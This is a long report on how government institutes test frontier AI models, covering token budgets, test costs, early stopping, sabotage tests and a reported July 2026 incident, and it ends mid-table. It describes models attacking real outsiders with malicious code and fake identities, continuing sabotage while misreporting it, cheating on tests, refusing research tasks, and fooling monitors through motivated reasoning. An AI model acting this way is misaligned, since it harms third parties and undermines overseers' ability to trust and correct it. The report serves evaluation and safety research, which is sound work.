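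The institute cautioned that it had tested only hacking, had made too few attempts to pin down any single success rate, and could not fully separate the model's skill from the effect of the software around it. Irregular's result makes it less likely that the pattern came from a quirk of the institute's set-up, since the company used its own tasks and measured the budget in turns. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's earlier study of its first two ranges, also found that performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off, across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

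### Seven tests and twelve models

The July study tested whether the effect went beyond hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), on five public tests in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added existing results from ten models on short hacking challenges and five models on The Last Ones. The newest was a later version of Mythos Preview.

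Each model made five attempts at each task. Within an attempt it could revise and resubmit its answer, and the attempt counted as a success if any submission was right. On the five public tests the researchers ran everything twice, once telling the model whether each answer was correct and once telling it only that the answer had been saved. In the hacking tests they always told the model when it had succeeded.

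| Test | Tasks | Largest budget (tokens) | Effect of extra tokens | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking challenges | 71 | 50 million | About 8% of tasks needed at least 10 million | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | 1, with 32 steps | 100 million | No full solution below 30 million | 3 of 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 points more than with 7.3 million | All 6 |
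| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 points more than with 16 million | Some |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 points more than with 1 million | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 points more than with 64,000 | One or two of 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 points more than with 16,000 | None |

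The fourth column compares the largest budget with the top of the range that published tests normally use. The software tests gained little because testers already run them with large budgets. But the institute found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%, so a tester who used a smaller budget would get much lower results.

Scores on HealthBench barely rose with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. The institute's explanation is that extra computing helps when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and does little when it can't. If so, hacking tests are among the worst places to save on tokens, because the model can see at once whether an attack worked.

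Two of the results need caution. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each task is worth more than eight points. The researchers also set a very low bar for "still improving". They divided the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 to get the gain per tenfold increase, and required at least one percentage point. A model that gained about 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens would pass. All ten models met this bar on the hacking challenges, but some may have had little left to gain.

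Readers cannot make this kind of judgement from most published scores. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the seven tests, including developers' safety documents and public league tables, and 42 did not disclose a token budget.

### The newest models lose most

The July study found that a low cap lowers newer models' scores more than older models', because newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded at them more consistently when they had large budgets. If a low cap lowered every model's score equally, testers could still compare models and follow the trend.

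The institute shows the effect with time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for one recent model from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and for the best models at the time from roughly two hours to 14.

The cap also changed the trend. The institute's doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend line was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. An increase of that size would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to roughly 2.9, and horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of about six-fold. A government that planned its defences around the slower rate would then expect a given ability many months too late.

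The exact hour estimates are uncertain. In May the AI Security Institute reported that the longest task in its set took a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon depends on extending a fitted curve past the data. It also reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at that cap. The study gives good evidence that low caps understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, but much weaker evidence of the size of the gap in hours.

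METR (2026) offers a sensible rule for individual tasks. If extra spending barely changes the score, the raw score is enough, provided the model had a reasonable budget. If extra spending raises the score a lot, testers need a measure that accounts for it. The UK institute now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks as its budget rises.

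### What a larger budget costs

The cost of a test is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full hacking test as 107 tasks with five attempts each, or 535 attempts in total. These could use up to 1.34 billion tokens with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to 26.75 billion with a cap of 50 million.

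The price depends on the kind of token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output, but only $0.20 per million for text it has already read and Anthropic's servers have stored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10, $50 and $1 for the same three categories. A model on a long task mostly rereads its own history, so the price of stored text matters most.

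If 97% of the tokens are stored history, 2% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens cost 0.97 × $0.20 + 0.02 × $8 + 0.01 × $40, or about $0.75, for Fable 5.2 and $1.67 for GPT-6 Astra. These prices look realistic, since the institute's figure for a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 is roughly $85, or $0.85 per million. Pricing every token as new input would overestimate the bill for Fable 5.2 about tenfold.

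| 535 attempts | Cap of 2.5 million tokens | Cap of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Most tokens they could use | 1.34 billion | 26.75 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About $1,000 | About $20,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About $2,200 | About $45,000 |

The actual cost would be lower because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. In March, the institute's attempts with a 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, 535 attempts would cost about $5,400.

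IFP's formula would give the US centre about $1 million a year for computing on a $15 million budget, or $0.7 million on the $10 million it gets from Congress. One hacking test of GPT-6 Astra at the larger cap would take at most 5% to 6% of that. Running the test on all 34 American models released in 2026 by early December would cost up to $1.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices, more than the centre's whole computing budget. The centre could afford large test budgets for the most important models but would have to use smaller ones for the rest.

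Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token of new input and output than Fable 5.1 did in September, but harder tasks can use so many more tokens that the added cost is many times the saving. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. If each of the 535 attempts used a billion tokens, the total cost would be about $400,000 with Fable 5.2 and $900,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

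Discounts help with simpler tests. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, in which customers send many requests together and wait longer for the answers. This works well for a set of biology questions but poorly for a hacking attempt, because each request depends on the previous answer and the model would have to wait hundreds of times.

### Attackers have budgets too

Real attackers could probably afford the attempts in these studies, so the scores are unlikely to exaggerate the danger by assuming too large a budget. A criminal group hoping to extort thousands of dollars would easily pay $10 or even $60 for an attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy cost a median of $168, and even a billion-token attempt would cost about $750 to $1,700 at the prices above.

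An attacker would care about the cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. A cost-conscious criminal would probably choose the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

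The institute suggests that testers could also use the lowest point to set their own budget. This would save money but miss the tasks that a model solves only with more tokens. A hostile government that wanted to get into one particular power station would keep spending past that point.

The objection does show that a single score at a huge budget is as incomplete as one at a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues note that small-budget results indicate what poorly funded attackers could do, and large-budget results what well-funded attackers could do. Testers can get both from the same set of long attempts by recording how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. Developers' preparedness frameworks set out which abilities call for stronger protection. Brown argued in a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that these frameworks should also account for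 realistic heavy use.

### Stopping early with optstop

Testers can also save computing by running fewer attempts. They normally fix the number in advance. If that number is ten, a model that passes an easy task on its first eight attempts still has to try it twice more. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, free software that determines during a test whether more attempts are worth running.

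As results come in, optstop estimates the model's success rate and a range, from θ_L to θ_U, that should contain the true rate with 97% probability. The software stops testing when the width of this range, W = θ_U − θ_L, falls below a target, which by default is 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points either side of the middle. It also stops when W has levelled off, because more attempts would add little. It applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks. If neither rule is met, the test runs to its planned end.

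Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because one success may be the most important result of the test. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies W by five before comparing it with the target, so the range must be five times narrower than usual before the test can stop.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts at each task. Pilditch ran all the attempts and recorded when optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of them. The scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most 0.022.

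Those were public tests of question answering and writing, run on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The savings would probably be much smaller in a hacking test, because optstop still needed about 320 to 820 attempts on tests scored as pass or fail, and the full hacking test in the cost example has only 535. The institute accepts that leaner tests offer smaller savings, but points out that cutting even a few long attempts can save a lot.

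The software cannot correct a token budget that is too low, because it controls the number of attempts, not their length. If a task needs 30 million tokens and the cap is 2.5 million, every attempt will fail, and optstop will give the tester a precise but wrong estimate of zero. Any extra attempts it runs to avoid missing rare successes would also be too short.

Pilditch lists other limits. Tasks must run in random order, which Inspect, the institute's testing software, does not do by default. The range can be too narrow when the true success rate is close to 0% or 100%. In one set of simulations, a range that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The main experiment never triggered the safeguard for rare successes, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. It also may not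 protect a model with a 5% success rate, which has a 36% chance of failing its first 20 attempts.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs with a cap of 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but that it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A tester with three days could still use short runs to see whether a model is much more capable than earlier ones, and then use long attempts on the hardest tasks.

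### Limits that money does not remove

Developers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. The institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, and using 26.75 billion tokens in that time would take about 6 million tokens a minute, day and night. Testers would have to arrange that capacity in advance with the developer, which would also need its machines for the launch.

Some attempts also take a long time however many machines a tester has, because each step depends on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. Short parallel attempts therefore suit question sets much better than cyber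 ranges.

Anthropic offers a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price of input and output. At best, that would cut a two-day attempt to about 19 hours. The real saving would be smaller because part of the time is spent waiting for scans and other programs to finish.

A government that pays the list price still doesn't get a proper test. On the public version of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's safeguards pass many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models, so an ordinary customer would partly be testing the weaker models. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default, which is awkward for a government with secret test questions. Free credits cover the bill, but they don't raise the limit on tokens per minute or make an attempt finish sooner.

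The institute avoids most of these problems with open-weight models, because it can run them on public machines such as Isambard-AI. It can keep its questions private and use as many tokens as its share of the machine allows. It can also train the models further, whereas OpenAI has closed its public fine-tuning service to new users. But the institute still has to find engineers who can keep a very large model running reliably for days.

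## Testing how models behave: limited access and the July 2026 incident

The hacking and biology tests described so far measure ability by setting a model a task and seeing how far it gets. Behavioural tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. They are harder to build, because testers have to think of situations in which a model might misbehave and make them look real. A score is also less useful, because testers need to know why the model acted as it did before they can say whether it would do the same elsewhere.

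### Tests for sabotage

Developers already use their own models for research, including safety research, and a model that secretly sabotaged this work could make later models less safe. In November 2025 the UK institute looked for such sabotage in Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. In AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, with tasks that would change how future models behaved or how much they could do on their own. The model could sabotage the work by weakening a safety feature, adding a hidden bug to monitoring software or corrupting the training data.

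None of the three models sabotaged anything, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks, citing concerns about the direction of the research or about helping with their own training. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but the testers could not learn from a refused task whether the model would have sabotaged it.

The institute had less than a week before release to run all its tests on Sonnet 4.5, and eight days to run them on Opus 4.5. By April 2026 it had built a larger set of 297 scenarios, which it ran on early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 and on the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the scenarios differed in the reason for the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. Each model had to finish the whole task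 without human help. Other models graded the transcripts, and staff checked the grades.

The institute again found no unprompted sabotage. The few cases that the graders flagged were grading errors, and the two new models almost never refused. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out rare sabotage. If the institute ran each scenario once, a model that sabotages one task in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^297) of never doing so in the test. A developer might give that model many thousands of research tasks, and it would then sabotage dozens or more. The institute noted in November that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success.

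A second test that April measured whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. The institute had another model write the start of a sabotage attempt, cut it off at various points, and presented it to the tested model as that model's own earlier work. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the attempt, its account to the user did not match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the two older models. It usually presented the sabotage as ordinary work, and the institute did not know why.

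The second test is less direct evidence, because a model rarely starts work with a record of its own bad intentions. But companies often use several models together, and one could take over a task that another had sabotaged. Something similar happened in the institute's tests three months later.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. A test that finds no sabotage is therefore weaker evidence that the model is trustworthy, because the model might have noticed the test.

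For the November study, the institute built a simulation of a company's real coding environment, using Petri, Anthropic's free tool for testing model behaviour. To check how convincing it was, the institute summarised tasks that its own staff had given to Claude Code and ran them through the simulation. Models could not reliably tell the resulting records from the real ones. When asked, though, they could still identify the sabotage scenarios as tests because of the tasks those scenarios contained.

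In April, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, but they did so only when the testers asked. This does not prove that they noticed while they were working. More scenarios of the same kind would not settle the matter, since a model that recognises one would probably recognise the others. Testers need tasks that tempt a model to misbehave but still look like ordinary work, which is difficult because the temptation makes the tasks unusual.

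Models can also learn a lot about where they are. In another experiment that month, the AI Security Institute put OpenClaw, a free AI agent, in a closed test environment and tried to hide who owned the environment. The agent still identified the institute and one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### What testers can see inside a model

Testers judge a model's reasons mainly from its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. Customers often see only a summary, so testers need the developer's permission to read the full text. For a study of cheating in July 2026, the UK institute did not have the full reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. By October, it had the full reasoning of every model in a study that included GPT-5.5.

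But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often broke the rules of a test without mentioning it in their reasoning text. Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the actions that broke the rules.

Testers also need versions of models without safeguards. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that in an earlier set of hacking tests, one model refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its developer's filter in 30%. For AISI's cyber tests, developers have switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

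A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it works. Testers with access to both could look for signs that a model takes its situation to be a test, even when it writes nothing about it. The institute can do this with open-weight models. Its study of Mythos 5's behaviour in July relied heavily on the model's reasoning and its answers to questions. The researchers listed this as a limitation because both came from the model under investigation and the researchers had no clear way to verify them.

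Information about how a model was trained would help testers explain its behavior. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not get this information for the top models. That hardly matters for measuring how well a model can hack, but without the information the institute could not confirm its main explanation of what happened in July.

### The incident of July 2026

In late July the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran the exercise 122 times on seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers' filters against hacking were off, as usual, and the models had open internet access so they could download tools.

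AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 19 actions, across ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

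The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and some of them used it against outsiders. No agent broke out of its test environment or attacked the institute's own systems. Agents in separate runs also helped one another. One left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Nine of the 43 runs were bad, but treating this as a rate of 21% is misleading because some runs influenced others.

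The actions took place between Saturday 25 July and Tuesday 28 July. On the Tuesday morning, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but detection had taken up to three days. The monitoring was there to protect the institute's systems in general, and no person or software was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.

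The institute named several causes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not clearly needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the misbehavior.

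The institute described a failure of judgement about risk and did not blame a shortage of staff. A larger team might still have caught the problem sooner, because watching runs live and checking that every task is solvable both take staff time.

An earlier episode had been a warning. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, the institute published its study of cheating, which described a model that faced another task made unsolvable by a set-up mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The institute then strengthened its own systems, but agents in its cyber tests could still reach the open internet. It had treated the episode mainly as a threat to itself, whereas the July incident threatened other people.

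The government tester had no model to sell and had to admit its own mistakes, so it is hard to suspect it of staging the incident. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators had wondered whether incidents like this were stunts to show off developers' new tools. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

The institute stressed that the public cannot get these models in the form it tested, but concluded that capable agents could cause harm when used inside companies or by people with privileged access.

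### Replaying the incident

The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. During the test, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really had mistaken them for fictional people, clearer instructions might be enough to fix the problem.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by restarting the model from just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading wording from the compacted summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm anyone. They ran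 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials, consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 31%. Clearer instructions therefore help a great deal but do not reliably prevent attacks.

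The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as fictional were also poor. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. Another was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They called this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model seemed to reach whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task.

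Five models besides Mythos 5, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, also frequently continued the attack in conditions where their output stated that it would harm real people. Of the seven models in that comparison, only Opus 5.5 never did. But the replays begin with the attack half finished, and preparing to attack counts as continuing, so they are better evidence of how models continue bad behaviour than of how often they start it.

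In a second, broader experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model went on to try to deliver harmful code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping, in the other runs |
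|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

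The last column matters as much as the scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse when an attack is easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Two ways to misread the result

If a model thinks it is being tested, these scores can make it look worse or better than it would be in real use. It may attack because it believes its targets are simulated and nobody will be hurt, or hold back because it believes testers are judging its behaviour.

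The first problem is worst for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses it received were invented, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra's 32% figure may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. For this reason, the institute excluded the model from its main analysis of the replays, although it still broke the rules of the exercise.

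The institute recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. OpenAI's figures also support it, because models said they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, all of which was real work. The argument is strongest when a model ignores evidence that its target is real, and weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which was right that it was in a simulation.

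The second problem is that models may recognise a test, which makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's have improved. The newer ones attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. When the testers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised a test of behaviour 45% of the time, and the newer models did so far more often. The researchers could not say how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour.

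Training data might have helped answer this. The institute suspects that Anthropic's training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that concludes they may continue. Its evidence is indirect, and its researchers wrote that they lacked the information about training needed for a confident explanation. Anthropic has that information. The two organisations worked closely together, and a few researchers on each side could read the uncensored transcripts, but the institute could still see much less than Anthropic's own staff. METR is to conduct an independent review with access to the transcripts.

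The institute published this work on 23 October, twelve weeks after the incident. It had a developer's cooperation, six named researchers and a real case to work from. A testing window of a week or two is too short for an investigation like that, so a behavioural test before release can show that a model misbehaved but will rarely show why.

### Reading the transcripts

After the incident, the institute reviewed about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It used software to search them. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 11,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work, to read them all.

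Cheating is a more routine reason to read transcripts. The institute counts a model as cheating when it breaks a task's rules or exceeds its limits to find a shortcut, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. All five models in its July study cheated. The Decoder reported rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats these rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss cases.

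Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check, because models did not consistently admit their actions and described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute therefore reviews transcripts by hand, with help from the monitor, for all the capability results it publishes.

The full hacking test described earlier has 535 attempts. At the rates in the July study, the monitor would flag between 42 and 75 of them. At half an hour each, an expert would need between 21 and 38 hours to check these, plus time to sample the rest for cheating that the monitor missed. This is manageable in a two-week window but a heavy load in three working days. The institute warned that faster releases could leave evaluators too little time for such checks. Cheating has already badly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

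The US centre has had to rely on software too. NIST says the centre has tested so many models on so many tasks that staff could not read every transcript, so they used language models to search for cheating. The centre also contributed to a joint paper with the UK institute on how to build such a search. According to NIST, testers put the records into a usable form, then design a scanner, check its results and revise it until it works well enough. Transect, the UK institute's transcript software, released in early October 2026, also helps staff check their interpretation of what an agent did against the transcript.

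Software makes the work possible but makes mistakes. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents. The search had missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

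Motivated reasoning causes a different kind of error. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that judges an agent by its stated reasons can accept the same bad argument the agent did. A monitor that checked each action against the list of permitted targets would be harder to fool, but someone would have to write that list accurately for each test.

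### Safer test environments

Twelve of the frontier models released in 2026 came out during the roughly nine weeks when the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. The simulated exercises could continue because they had no contact with the internet, and on 28 September the institute published its results for GPT-6 Astra.

In its August report, the institute promised three main changes. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and new network controls would limit what an agent could do with it. Monitoring would flag or block forbidden actions as they happened. Staff would also check that each task was set up correctly and that a model could solve it within the rules. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's update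 that month, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, described the changes and the remaining work.

A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would if used by a real attacker, who can go online. Precise controls, such as letting an agent download tools but not post messages, reduce this problem, though staff have to design and test them for each range. Live monitoring costs money and may stop a harmless run by mistake. The institute accepts these drawbacks and wrote that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

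The institute has found it harder to keep its promise to check each task's set-up. It made the set-up error on Zero Energy in November, though that one put no outsiders at risk.

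## Contractors, partners and outside auditors

Both testing bodies already rely on outsiders for some of their work. SpecterOps helped design the UK institute's cyber ranges, and Irregular ran its own hacking tests alongside the institute's in the March study of token budgets. Smith reports that the US centre brings in experts through guest posts and collaborations with non-profits as well as ordinary hiring. Some newer plans would hand the testing itself to research centres, auditors or licensed companies.

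### What outsiders can supply

Governments use contractors mostly to get the time of people they can't hire. A security company can pay its best hackers far more than a civil servant earns, because it spreads the cost over many clients. The company also has a team in place, so work can start as soon as both sides sign a contract.

The US centre has little money for outside help. By IFP's ratios, the $10 million that Congress provides would leave about $0.85 million a year for contracts and grants. That would pay for about two specialists at IFP's figure for the cost of a federal employee, and fewer at market rates.

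Some tests need a laboratory, and building one for a few tests a year makes little sense. Signature Science's *National Security* advertises a service for AI developers in which the company's scientists follow a protocol a model has written, order the DNA and reagents it suggests, and run the experiment. This shows whether the instructions work, which a set of questions cannot do.

Outside testers could also help when releases bunch together, as in September 2026, when six American models would have needed testing in the same week. But a testing company would need the developer's consent, access to the government's secret tasks and practice with the government's software, and arranging all that takes more than a week. The government would have to choose companies months ahead and pay them to stay available in quiet periods.

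The UK institute also pays outsiders to invent methods. In 2024 it offered bounties, or rewards, for new tests of dangerous abilities. A year later it launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on subjects such as preventing misuse and keeping AI under human oversight. Grants are up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so the fund could support 25 projects at the maximum. Grants reach academics who would not take a government job, but their results come too late for a model due out next week. Bounties bring in ideas cheaply, but the institute's own specialists have to check every entry.

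### A chemistry test made with Scale AI

The US centre's best-documented partnership is with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing software for governments and businesses. The two announced it in February 2025, and Scale released their first joint test, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Scale contributed its experience building tests, and the centre contributed its knowledge of the risks.

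DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Older tests mostly used plainly harmful requests, which are fairly easy for a model to recognise.

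Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, which left room to measure improvement. The models often judged the seriousness of a question differently from the experts. Even when a model identified that an answer might be misused, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

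That finding is more useful than the accuracy scores because it points to a weakness that developers can fix. A model isn't necessarily wrong to answer an ambiguous question, but its answers should depend on the balance of risk and benefit. Scale also wants to learn how much a novice gains from using a model. That requires a trial with volunteers, because the accuracy scores don't measure it.

The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal agency can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but can't pay its partner. This suits a centre with very little money. Scale gains a close relationship with a possible customer. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government wanted.

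The arrangement was slow, taking 20 months from announcement to release. A test that takes that long has to be hard enough to stay useful through several generations of models. An unexpected benefit was that Scale released results on frontier models after the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its own reviews.

Fenkell also stressed that governments need questions that models have never seen. Keeping DualChem's questions secret depends partly on Scale, which also works for private companies. Meta, one of the developers the centre may want to test, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Nothing suggests that any questions have leaked. But a government that uses a supplier with such ties needs a contract that bars the supplier from sharing the questions with anyone who trains models, and someone to check that the supplier complies.

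### What has to stay in government

Some testing is hard to contract out. Tests based on classified knowledge of weapons need staff with security clearance. Access is also hard to transfer, because developers give unreleased models to particular testers on particular terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators work with little more than the public version of a model, and rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch. It cited tests by the UK institute and the US centre as examples of deeper access. A government that contracted out its tests might therefore learn less.

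Governments also have to decide what a result means. Fenkell agreed that the government must analyse the findings and make policy. To do that well, officials need to be able to recognise a weak test, and they lose that skill if they stop running tests themselves.

Brundage and colleagues recount that the American aviation regulator delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its own 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Congress limited this delegation after two crashes killed 346 people. The comparison with AI testing is imperfect, because Boeing was checking its own aircraft, whereas an outside contractor would be a separate company from the AI developer. But a regulator that can't judge a contractor's work would still have to trust the contractor.

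Contracts also take staff time to manage. Someone has to define the task, check the set-up and read the results, and mistakes can happen between organisations, as they did between Anthropic and its testing partner. The quality of the work is also hard to judge, because *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O’Shaughnessy, 2026) describes building tests that reliably measure what assessors want as "notoriously difficult".

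Conflicts of interest are the most persistent problem, because the few companies that can test frontier models also work for developers. Irregular, for example, has assessed models for developers. A company that wants more work from OpenAI has a reason to test OpenAI's models less rigorously for a government. Governments can ask suppliers for their client lists and reject those that work for the developer in question, but this sometimes leaves no qualified supplier.

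### Plans to hand over the testing

Three proposals in 2026 would give outsiders the main job of assessing models or the companies that make them.

| Plan | Who assesses | Who pays | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | Non-profit centres that work for government | Government | Federal agencies |
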